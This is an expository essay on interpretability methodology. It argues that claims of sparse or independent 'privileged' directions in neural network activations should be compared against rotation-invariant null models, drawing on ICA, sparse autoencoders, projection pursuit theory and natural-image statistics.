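# Should claims that sparse or independent features are privileged be tested against a rotation-invariant null model?

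## What does it mean to call a set of directions privileged?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Each layer produces a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called an *activation*, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position is a token (a word or piece of a word), and $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 Small and several thousand in larger models. A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in the same $d$-dimensional space, and the projection $v^\top x$ measures how far the activation extends along it.

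Much of this research rests on the hypothesis that some directions carry meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat *features*, the properties of the input that a network represents, as directions. When several features are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is the weighted sum of their directions, $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$. They admit that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find, and remark that cat and car seem like two features, while cat+car and cat−car seem like mixtures. This difference is hard to explain geometrically. If the cat and car directions are perpendicular, their sum and difference (rescaled to unit length) are the same pair of axes turned by 45 degrees, and either pair exactly reconstructs every point in the plane they share.

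A *rotation* here is any change of coordinates by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which preserves lengths and angles. This includes reflections. A set of directions is *privileged* only relative to a specified property, and it is privileged if it differs from its rotated versions in that property.

### Neurons, independent components and sparse dictionaries

Researchers pick out candidate directions in three main ways. The easiest is to take the neurons, which are the coordinate axes of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative entries with zero. This method requires no fitting, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that there is little reason to expect features to line up with the axes of a transformer's residual stream,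 the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) learns its directions from the data. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two microphones in a room where two people are talking: each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to get the voices back. The model is

$$x = As,$$

where the entries of $s$ are statistically independent sources and $A$ is an unknown square matrix whose columns are the directions. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain arbitrary, so users set each source's variance to one. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, apply the method to three language models, with a million activations per residual-stream layer.

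A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units, its *latents*. In the notation of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), the encoder computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

with $\sigma$ a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The decoder then forms

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

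and training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training also has to control the lengths of the decoder's columns, because otherwise the optimiser could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $z$ and stretching the columns. The decoder's columns are the *dictionary*, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls them feature directions. There are usually far more columns than activation dimensions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with eight latents for every dimension of the activation.

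### Whitening leaves one rotation free

ICA shows most clearly where rotation enters, because its usual first step, *whitening*, fixes everything except a rotation. Whitening applies a linear map $V$ that makes the data uncorrelated, with unit variance in every direction. If the centred activations have an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $V$ must satisfy $V \Sigma V^\top = I$. The choice $V = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ satisfies this, and so does $Q\Sigma^{-1/2}$ for any rotation $Q$, since $Q I Q^\top = I$.

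Any two whitening matrices differ only by a rotation. Suppose $V_1$ and $V_2$ both whiten the data, and let $Q = V_2 V_1^{-1}$. Because $\Sigma = V_1^{-1}(V_1^{-1})^\top$, we get $QQ^\top = V_2 \Sigma V_2^\top = I$, so $Q$ is a rotation. Means and covariances therefore determine the whitened coordinates up to a rotation, and they contain no information about which rotation to choose.

Applying the same whitening step to the ICA model gives $\tilde{x} = VAs = \tilde{A}s$. The sources are uncorrelated with unit variance, so $I = \tilde{A}\tilde{A}^\top$, and the unknown matrix is now a rotation. *Independent component analysis via nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation* (2012) counts $d^2$ unknowns in the original problem. The covariance determines $d(d+1)/2$ of them and leaves $d(d-1)/2$ undetermined. For GPT-2 Small, these numbers are 295,296 and 294,528.

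To settle those, ICA uses the shape of the distribution along each direction, not just its variance. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than its parts, so the sources should be the least Gaussian directions. One measure of this is *excess kurtosis*, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one is $E[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a variable with heavy tails. If every source has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, a direction that mixes them with weights $u_i$ (whose squares sum to one) has excess kurtosis $\kappa \sum_i u_i^4$. This is $\kappa$ along a single source, $\kappa/2$ halfway between two sources, and $\kappa/768$ for an even mix of 768. If the sources are Gaussian, $\kappa$ is zero and every rotation gives the same distribution, so ICA cannot identify them.

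Whitening gives the data equal variance in every direction, but it does not necessarily make the distribution spherically symmetric (unchanged by every rotation). The difference matters here because rotating whitened data can still change its distribution. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) is therefore wrong, if taken literally, when it explains the nickname "sphereing" by the intuition that whitening "maps the data into a spherically symmetric distribution".

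The directions that give a sparse description of data can differ from those that give independent coordinates, as an example that Hyvärinen and Oja use for another purpose shows. The data are four equally likely points in the plane, (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0), and are white up to a constant factor. The axes give a sparse description because each coordinate is zero half the time, whereas the coordinates along the diagonals are never zero. But the diagonal coordinates are independent, since all four combinations of signs are equally likely. The axis coordinates are dependent because the second must be zero whenever the first is nonzero.

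### Null models

An observed difference between directions is hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference would appear if no direction were privileged. A *null model* provides this comparison by generating artificial data that lacks the claimed structure but keeps other stated properties of the real data. For claims about directions, the natural choice is a rotation-invariant null, whose distribution stays the same under every rotation, such as a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The *spherical null* preserves more of the real data by keeping the length of each whitened activation and replacing its direction with a uniformly random one.

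Intuition is a poor guide to angles in high dimensions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction usually lies within a degree or two of perpendicular to any given axis, so we should expect near-perpendicular angles even without any structure. In a 2026 post on the geometry of the residual stream, Guda nonetheless calls it striking that the output direction of the token a model predicts lies 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which activations vary most.

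A null model is also different from a set of random directions. Liu and Han compare their ICA components with random directions through the same real activations, which they call a null baseline. This comparison shows whether the components are unusual among the directions in this data. But ICA searches for the most non-Gaussian directions, so in any finite sample the directions it finds will be more non-Gaussian than random ones. Running the same search on null data shows how much of that difference comes from the search itself.

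### Three senses of "privileged"

The oldest use of "privileged" in this literature is architectural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) starts with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. Nothing singles out the original axes, so the basis is non-privileged. An elementwise activation function "breaks the symmetry". ReLU, for example, maps $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. But rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along.

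*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) makes this exact by collecting the invertible matrices $A$ that can pass through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, meaning that some invertible $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Ax) = B\sigma(x)$ for all $x$. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only permutations of the neurons combined with positive rescalings qualify, and the only rotations among those are the permutations, which just relabel the neurons. For GELU and SiLU, smoother functions common in language models, *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also finds only permutations. This kind of privilege can encourage features to align with the basis but doesn't guarantee it, and Elhage and colleagues stress that features in a layer with a privileged basis often fail to align with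 it.

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. Every operation reads from the stream and writes to it through a linear map, so one could rotate the stream and all those maps together and keep the same function. (LayerNorm, a rescaling step, is a slight exception.) Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain "no privileged basis" as the absence of any reason to expect individual coordinates to have a particular meaning or significant property. Yet certain coordinates in trained models do stand out, and by elimination Elhage et al. came to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient history. Adam isn't part of the network's equations, but it can still single out axes because the trained network depends on the coordinates in which Adam ran. Architectural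 privilege is best defined broadly enough to include this effect of the optimizer.

A *statistical* claim is that activations are distributed differently along these directions than along rotated ones, for instance more sparsely or more independently. Architecture can cause this. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks whose activation functions were built to single out directions other than the standard axes, and whose activations then clustered around those directions. Some statistical privilege is trivial, however. Before whitening, the axes of greatest variance differ from their rotated versions by construction. After a ReLU, activations are never negative along the neuron axes, which already distinguishes those axes from almost any rotated set. Because a statistical claim can be true for trivial reasons like these, anyone making one should specify the statistic and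 the preprocessing.

In the *functional* sense, a set of directions is privileged when the network computes with it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses this sense when it examines which transformations of a representation leave the network's accuracy unchanged. Evidence has to come from interventions or from downstream weights. For example, Arora and colleagues report that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

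Guda proposes that directions must at least be statistically distinct to be called "privileged", and treats effects on behaviour as something further. In one experiment, Guda used a fixed random rotation to scramble chosen components of the residual stream at every step of text generation. Scrambling the highest-variance components (after removing the predicted token's direction) changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace took about 23 tokens on average to change the output. However, a random subspace of that size carries little of the variance, so the two disturbances differ in size as well as direction, and Guda concedes that the control is not a clean null.

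### When there are more directions than dimensions

Strictly speaking, SAE dictionaries are not bases. A basis of a $d$-dimensional space has exactly $d$ vectors, all linearly independent. SAEs use more than $d$ because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with five features and two dimensions, and when the features were sparse enough, the five directions formed a pentagon. Five vectors in a plane cannot be linearly independent, so a point does not have unique coordinates in terms of them. If the columns of $W$ are the directions and $Wz = x$, then $W(z + n) = x$ for every $n$ with $Wn = 0$. The encoder and the sparsity penalty determine which of these infinitely many codes is used.

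One can still rotate the dictionary as a whole, replacing $W$ by $QW$, which keeps every angle between its entries. The claim of privilege then means that, at equal reconstruction error, the activations have sparser codes in $W$ than in its rotated copies. The SAE loss stays exactly the same when the activations, encoder, decoder and decoder bias are all rotated together. On data from a rotation-invariant null, every rotated copy of a trained SAE therefore does equally well in expectation, so any advantage of one orientation must come from the data. A second dictionary, trained from scratch on null data, is a harder and fairer baseline than a rotated copy, which has not been fitted to any data.

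Some researchers make the stronger claim that the dictionary recovers the true features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lays out the case for it. If a network represents latent variables linearly, and those variables are sparse enough, results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantee that sparse coding can recover them, though not their order. The guarantee assumes that sparse latent variables exist. A dictionary that gives sparse codes is evidence for that assumption only if data without such variables would have given less sparse codes.

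### Which sense can a rotation-invariant null test?

The statistical sense of privilege is the obvious one to test against a rotation-invariant null model. Architectural privilege needs no data, because it follows from the network's equations and training algorithm whether or not the activations reflect it. Functional privilege depends on how later layers use an activation, which a null model of the activations leaves out. Two networks could have identical distributions of activations at some layer, and their later layers could still use different directions. Neither rejecting the null nor failing to reject it would therefore show whether a network uses a given direction.

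People often blur these senses by arguing from one to another. They find that some directions give sparse activations, infer that those directions reflect real structure, and conclude that the network probably uses them. A rotation-invariant null helps test the first inference, which is weaker the sparser data can look when no direction is special.

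## How can data with no preferred direction look sparse?

Activations can look sparse along a direction for two reasons that have nothing to do with that direction. If the lengths of the vectors vary a lot, every projection has a sharp peak and heavy tails. And if a researcher searches many directions with limited data, some will look sparse by chance.

### Length times direction

Every spherically symmetric vector has the form $x = ru$, where $r$ is its length, $u$ is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction, and the two are independent. This is because a uniformly random rotation leaves the distribution of $x$ unchanged, by assumption, and makes its direction uniform whatever its length. The projection of $x$ onto a fixed unit vector $w$ is $r\,(w^\top u)$, which has the same distribution for every $w$. Every statistic of a projection, including measures of sparsity such as kurtosis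 or the share of values near zero, is therefore the same in all directions.

The standard Gaussian is a familiar distribution with no preferred direction. Its squared length has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so in 768 dimensions nearly all vectors have lengths within a few per cent of $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) keeps the directions uniform but lets the lengths follow another distribution. A two-parameter model of this kind fitted natural images better than the model behind ICA.

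Changing the lengths has a price, which is independence. John Herschel in 1850 and James Clerk Maxwell in 1860 proved a result that now usually carries Maxwell's name: if a random vector in two or more dimensions is spherically symmetric and its coordinates are independent, then it is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. (A vector that is always zero counts as a Gaussian with variance zero.)

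The proof is short if the vector has a continuous, positive density $p$. By symmetry, $\log p(x)$ depends only on the squared length, so $\log p(x) = G(\|x\|^2)$ for some function $G$. By independence, $\log p(x)$ is also a sum of terms that each involve one coordinate. Let $h(s) = G(s) - G(0)$. Setting all coordinates but one to zero shows that coordinate $i$ contributes $h(x_i^2)$, apart from a constant. With two nonzero coordinates whose squares are $a$ and $b$, this gives

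$$h(a+b) = h(a) + h(b).$$

The only continuous solutions are linear, so $h(s) = -cs$ and $p(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-c\|x\|^2}$. The density must integrate to one, so $c$ is positive and the distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. For random vectors without a density, the same argument works with the characteristic function $E[e^{it^\top x}]$, which always exists and is continuous.

If spherically symmetric data are not Gaussian, their coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated. ICA assumes that some set of directions gives independent components. That assumption is false here, but the algorithm will still return a set of directions.

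### One variance shared by all coordinates

A Gaussian scale mixture is the easiest way to get heavy tails without a preferred direction. First draw a positive number $v$, then draw a Gaussian vector with variance $v$ in every direction. In symbols, $x = \sqrt{v}\,g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector independent of $v$. For a given $v$, the projection $y = w^\top x$ is Gaussian with variance $v$ and fourth moment $3v^2$. Averaging over $v$ gives $E[y^2] = E[v]$ and $E[y^4] = 3E[v^2]$, so the kurtosis is

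$$\frac{E[y^4]}{E[y^2]^2} = \frac{3\,E[v^2]}{E[v]^2}.$$

Subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of $3\,\mathrm{Var}(v)/E[v]^2$. The direction $w$ has dropped out, and the excess is positive whenever $v$ varies at all.

*The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (Javed, 2026) derives a more general formula in which the Gaussian part can have any covariance matrix. For a pure scale mixture, the variance along $w$ cancels from the ratio, so the excess kurtosis is the same in all directions even before whitening. Javed's family also allows the mean to shift along a fixed vector $\lambda$ as $v$ changes, which creates a preferred direction. For example, if $v$ has a gamma distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, $\lambda$ has length one, and the Gaussian part is isotropic, the excess kurtosis is 1.5 perpendicular to $\lambda$ and about 2.6 along it.

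For a numerical example without any such shift, let $v$ be 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. Then

$$E[v] = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, \qquad E[v^2] = 0.05 + 3.2 = 3.25,$$

so the kurtosis is 9.75 and the excess is 6.75 in every direction. A histogram of any projection would look convincingly sparse. About 33 per cent of the values lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero, against 20 per cent for a Gaussian, and 2.7 per cent lie more than three standard deviations out, about ten times the Gaussian share.

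The coordinates of the vector are all quiet or all active together, even though this histogram looks like that of a single feature that is usually quiet and occasionally active. If one coordinate is larger than 3, then $v$ was almost certainly 4, so the variance of every other coordinate is also 4, rather than the average of 1.

Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of sparsity. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the example of a variable that equals $a$ or $-a$ with probability $p$ each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is $(1-6p)/(2p)$, which is 47 if the variable is zero 98 per cent of the time but 0, the same as for a Gaussian, if it is zero two thirds of the time. The point about spherical data doesn't depend on the measure, though, because a projection of such data has the same distribution in every direction.

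### Random projections tell the two models apart

If each of 49 coordinates instead has its own variance $v_i$, drawn independently from the same two values, each coordinate has the same histogram as before, with an excess kurtosis of 6.75. But the coordinates are now independent sources of the kind ICA assumes. Looking at one coordinate at a time would not distinguish this model from the shared-variance one.

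Other directions do. A direction with weights $w_i$ has excess kurtosis $6.75\sum_i w_i^4$, and Forré proves that the maximum occurs only along the source axes. To average this over random directions, write a standard Gaussian vector as $g = rw$, with length $r$ and direction $w$. Since $r^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, $E[r^4] = d^2 + 2d$. Each Gaussian coordinate has fourth moment 3, so

$$3 = E[g_i^4] = E[r^4]\,E[w_i^4], \qquad E[w_i^4] = \frac{3}{d(d+2)}.$$

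Adding up the $d$ coordinates gives $3/(d+2)$. With 49 sources, the average excess kurtosis across random directions is therefore $6.75 \times 3/51$, or about 0.40, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. In 768 dimensions the average would be 0.026.

| | One shared variance | 49 separate variances |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis along an axis | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Average over random directions | 6.75 | 0.40 |
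| Along an even mix of all axes | 6.75 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between the squares of two coordinates | 0.26 | 0 |

The same calculation applies to any whitened data. The excess kurtosis, averaged over random directions, is

$$\frac{3\,E[\|x\|^4]}{d(d+2)} - 3,$$

which depends only on the lengths. A spherical null keeps those lengths, so it gives every direction this average value. The only thing it removes is the variation between directions. High kurtosis along a proposed feature direction is therefore weak evidence until we know how high it is along random directions in the same data.

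A theorem from statistics extends this from the fourth moment to the whole histogram. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, showed that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. "Most" refers to directions drawn at random without looking at the data. As Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, state the conditions, two things have to hold as $d$ grows:

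- the squared length divided by $d$ approaches one for nearly all vectors;
- the inner product of two independently drawn vectors, divided by $d$, approaches zero.

If the second condition holds but the scaled squared lengths $\|x\|^2/d$ still vary as the dimension grows, typical projections approach a Gaussian scale mixture whose variances follow the distribution of $\|x\|^2/d$. Dümbgen and Zerial proved that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient. The theorem describes a limit, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

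None of this requires the data to be Gaussian or spherically symmetric. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian just because several projections look normal. The 49 independent sources, for example, are not Gaussian, even though several of their projections look normal.

Heavy tails along random directions do not rule out independent sources either. In one of their examples, each of $d$ independent coordinates equals $\sqrt{d}$ with probability of about $\lambda/d$ and is otherwise zero. About $\lambda$ coordinates are active at a time, however large $d$ is, so the vector's length varies noticeably with the number of active coordinates. Random projections then approach a scale mixture whose variance has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and the formula above gives an excess kurtosis of $3/\lambda$. With five active sources on average, that is 0.6 in any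 number of dimensions. The excess kurtosis along the coordinate axes is much higher, at about $d/\lambda$, or roughly 150 in 768 dimensions. It is therefore safer to compare the proposed directions with random ones than to check only whether random projections look Gaussian.

### Searching noise for structure

The results so far apply to directions fixed before anyone looks at the data. ICA uses the data to choose its directions, as does *projection pursuit*, the general practice of searching for projections that look interesting.

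Such a search can find false structure by pointing $w$ at a single sample. If $w$ is the direction of one of $n$ samples of pure Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, that sample projects to its own length, about $\sqrt{d}$, while the others project to ordinary Gaussian values. The one outlier adds about $d^2/n$ to the fourth moment. With a million samples, the measured excess kurtosis along $w$ is about 0.59 for $d = 768$ and 16.6 for $d = 4{,}096$, although the true value is zero in every direction. For a direction fixed in advance, the sampling error would be about $\sqrt{24/n}$, or 0.005. A search that maximises kurtosis therefore needs $n$ to be large compared with $d^2$, not just with $d$. Measures that grow more slowly than the fourth power are less sensitive to one outlier.

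Varying lengths make the problem worse. In the two-variance mixture with 768 dimensions and a million samples, pointing $w$ at one of the long vectors raises the measured excess kurtosis from 6.75 to about 16. A search on spherically symmetric data will therefore return directions that look much sparser than random ones. Searching Gaussian noise for comparison would understate this difference.

When there are more dimensions than samples, the search can go further and produce a histogram of the researcher's choice. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, outline the construction. Let the columns of the $d \times n$ matrix $X$ be the samples, and let $a$ be a list of $n$ numbers with the desired histogram. Then

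$$w_0 = X(X^\top X)^{-1}a$$

satisfies $X^\top w_0 = a$, so the samples project exactly onto the chosen numbers. The remaining requirement is that the direction have length one. For Gaussian samples, the squared length of $w_0$ is about the mean square of the numbers in $a$ divided by $\gamma - 1$, where $\gamma = d/n$. If this is less than one, we can add a component perpendicular to all the samples, which lengthens the vector without changing any projection.

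Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied which distributions a search over projections can find. Their main theorems assume that the coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and that the dimension $d$ and sample size $n$ both go to infinity while $d/n$ approaches a limit $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is infinite, then for any distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. If $\gamma$ is finite but above one, this still holds for every distribution with mean zero and second moment below $\gamma - 1$, but no projection approximates a distribution with second moment above $(\sqrt{\gamma}+1)^2$.

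With fewer dimensions than samples, the search has less room. For $\gamma$ between zero and one, Bickel and colleagues prove that it can still reach mixtures of the form

$$\frac{\gamma}{L}\,G + \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{L}\Big)\Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian, $L$ is any constant above one, and $G$ is any mean-zero distribution with second moment below $L - 1$. In other words, a small share of the samples can follow almost any pattern while the rest look Gaussian, much like a feature that is rarely active. The cumulative distribution of a projection cannot differ from the Gaussian one by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\gamma)}$, however, and if $\gamma$ is zero, all projections are asymptotically Gaussian, including those found by searching.

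Some of these results extend to independent coordinates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but not to scale mixtures, whose coordinates are dependent. When $\gamma$ is finite and positive, directions that combine only a few coordinates (a number that becomes negligible relative to $n$) are an exception, because all of their projections are asymptotically Gaussian. Picking the most striking single neuron searches only such directions, so it is much less likely to find structure by chance than ICA, which can combine all $d$ coordinates.

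For a typical interpretability dataset, with a million activations, how much this matters depends on the statistic. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, study the same Gaussian noise and find that the largest possible departure of a projection from a standard Gaussian, measured by Wasserstein distance, is exactly $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the limit. Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other, and for 768 dimensions and a million samples the maximum is only 0.028. The projection that attains it has a Gaussian distribution with slightly too much variance, not a sparse one. It lies along the direction where the sample varies most, and whitening the sample would remove the excess variance. The small distance is compatible with the kurtosis of 0.59 above, because moving one value in a million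 a long way changes the fourth moment but hardly changes the histogram.

A search can also miss a preferred direction that does exist. Javed simulated ten-dimensional data whose kurtosis was highest along $\lambda$ and looked for the direction of greatest sample kurtosis. With gamma-distributed variances and an isotropic Gaussian part, the average absolute cosine between the direction found and $\lambda$ was 0.40 with 1,000 samples and 0.64 with 10,000, compared with about 0.26 for a random direction.

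The usual safeguard is to test the chosen direction on fresh data. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) examines this safeguard for searches that minimise kurtosis, which look for clusters instead of heavy tails. In the paper's model, a mixture of Gaussians occupies a few dimensions and pure Gaussian noise fills the rest. If the sample size $n$ is even and there are at least $n-1$ noise dimensions, some direction made entirely of noise has a sample excess kurtosis of $-2$, the lowest possible value, as if the data formed two equal, tight clusters. Splitting the sample exposes the false direction but does not help find the right one. The paper's remedy is to search only the dimensions that can contain signal, which requires knowing them in advance. Even then, its bound for reliably finding a direction with excess kurtosis $\kappa$ requires a sample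 size proportional to the number of dimensions searched divided by $\kappa^2$, up to logarithmic and model-dependent factors.

Sparse autoencoders add another kind of freedom, since a large enough dictionary can give sparse reconstructions even when its directions are random. For any of these methods, fresh data can reveal directions that looked sparse only because of the search, but it cannot correct for varying lengths. In new samples from the two-variance mixture, every direction, including the one the search picked, still has an excess kurtosis of 6.75. Repeating the whole search on data from a spherical null accounts for both effects.

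## What did the spherical baseline show about natural images?

Vision researchers faced this problem long before sparse autoencoders existed. In the 1990s, two groups searched small patches of photographs for sparse or independent directions, and both found edges. Researchers took another decade to work out how much of the sparsity was due to the edges.

### Edge filters from sparse coding and ICA

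A patch of 16×16 pixels is a vector with 256 entries. A direction in that space is itself a small picture, called a *filter*, and projecting a patch onto it measures how strongly the patch resembles that picture. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain why simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex, respond to bars and edges at a particular place, orientation and scale. They modelled each patch as a weighted sum of 192 learned pictures. Much like the SAE loss, their training objective penalised reconstruction error and codes that spread activity over many coefficients. However, their algorithm solved for each patch's coefficients instead of using an encoder.

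After about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, the vast majority of the learned pictures were localised and oriented, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, up from 7.0 at the start of training, when the pictures were random.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, found similar filters with ICA. In a conference version (1996), they reported that the ICA filters had sparser outputs than filters from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. They suggested that simple cells form "an information-theoretic co-ordinate system for images".

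The filters matched what physiologists had measured in the brain, even though the algorithms used no data from the brain, so it was natural to read them as the structure of images. Olshausen and Field had also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from sparse pixels, gratings or striped patches, and it recovered the right parts each time. All of these images contained sparse parts, so the tests could not show what the algorithm would find in images without any.

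Olshausen and Field ran a null model for PCA. They randomised the phases of the images, which scrambles edges but keeps the amplitude at each spatial frequency, and PCA returned components that looked the same. They concluded that the orientation of the leading components does not come from oriented structure in the images. But this null would have been too easy for sparse coding to beat, because phase-randomised images are nearly Gaussian and so lack heavy tails in any direction.

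### Why random filters also have heavy tails

Filters can produce sparse outputs without being trained. *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) cites a 1996 finding by Baddeley that a wide variety of filters have highly kurtotic outputs on natural images, even a filter with random weights that sum to zero. This fits poorly with ICA's model, under which a random filter's output should look more Gaussian as the patches grow.

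Varying contrast is a simple explanation. Once we subtract the average brightness, a smooth patch of sky is a short vector and a busy patch of foliage is a long one. Raising a patch's contrast multiplies the output of every zero-mean filter by the same factor. This is the Gaussian scale mixture of the previous section, with local contrast as the shared variance. The explanation also fits an observation, which Lyu and Simoncelli credit to Ruderman, that dividing filtered pixels by the local standard deviation makes their histograms approximately Gaussian.

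Varying contrast explains why every direction has heavy tails, but not why the distribution should be close to spherical. That is partly because features occur at arbitrary positions. Suppose two striped filters differ only by a quarter-cycle shift in their stripes. If a patch contains matching stripes of strength $A$ at phase $\varphi$, the two outputs are roughly $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$. When all phases are equally likely, the pair of outputs is spread evenly around a circle of radius $A$. Eichhorn and colleagues credit Zetzsche, Krieger and Wegmann (1999) with finding this symmetry in such pairs.

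Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) acknowledge in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that the outputs of methods such as ICA are never completely independent when applied to natural images. One reason is that objects in a scene hide one another, whereas ICA assumes that sources add. Two filter outputs can be uncorrelated even though the size of one predicts the variance of the other, and no further linear transformation removes this dependence.

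### ICA against a random rotation

Earlier estimates of how much the edge filters contribute differed widely. One group had reported an advantage for ICA over PCA of more than 100 per cent on colour images and about 20 per cent on grey ones. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same photographs, partly because those photographs were the most favourable to ICA. They drew about 40,000 patches of 7×7 pixels, which gives 147 dimensions in colour and 49 in grey, and handled the average brightness of each patch separately. They repeated everything on ten pairs of training and test sets.

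Their control was *random whitening*, which whitens the patches and then applies a random rotation. ICA also whitens first, so any difference between the two comes from the choice of rotation. They compared the methods on three criteria.

The first is *multi-information*, the quantity that ICA tries to minimise. For filter outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is

$$I(y) = \sum_k h(y_k) - h(y),$$

where $h$ denotes entropy. It is zero exactly when the outputs are independent. The joint entropy $h(y)$ is hard to estimate in many dimensions, but a rotation does not change it. Comparing two rotations therefore takes only the entropies of the individual outputs, which are easy to estimate.

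The second criterion, *log-loss*, is the average of $-\log_2 p(y)$ on test patches, where $p$ is the density that a model assigns to them. Lower is better. For ICA and random whitening, the model treats the outputs as independent and fits a curve to each histogram. Eichhorn and colleagues added a spherical model, which depends only on the length $r$ of the whitened patch. It spreads the density of the lengths evenly over the sphere of each radius:

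$$p(y) = \frac{p_r(r)}{S_n(r)}, \qquad p_r(r) = \frac{r^{u-1}e^{-r/s}}{s^u\,\Gamma(u)},$$

where $S_n(r)$ is the surface area of a sphere of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions. The length follows a gamma distribution with two parameters, and matching its mean and variance to the data gives $s = \mathrm{Var}(r)/E[r]$ and $u = E[r]^2/\mathrm{Var}(r)$.

| Bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
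| Multi-information removed by random whitening | 4.069 | 3.125 |
| Further reduction with PCA | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Further reduction with ICA | 0.135 | 0.077 |
| Log-loss gain over random whitening: ICA | 0.164 | 0.088 |
| Log-loss gain over random whitening: spherical model | 0.276 | 0.287 |

ICA's advantage over random whitening was only 3.20 per cent of its total reduction in multi-information for colour patches, and 2.39 per cent for grey ones. PCA, whose filters are not localised edges, achieved nearly half of that advantage. ICA's share stayed at about 3 per cent with larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce another group's earlier figure of 100 per cent, and they could not trace the discrepancy because they did not know how that group had estimated it.

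The spherical model's log-loss gain was 1.7 times ICA's for colour patches and 3.3 times ICA's for grey ones. Not counting the whitening matrix, which both models need, ICA fits 10,440 parameters for colour patches (10,296 for the rotation and 144 for the shapes of the histograms), while the spherical model fits two. For grey patches, the gap of 0.199 bits per component between the two models adds up to between nine and ten bits per patch, so the spherical model gives a typical test patch a density several hundred times higher than ICA does.

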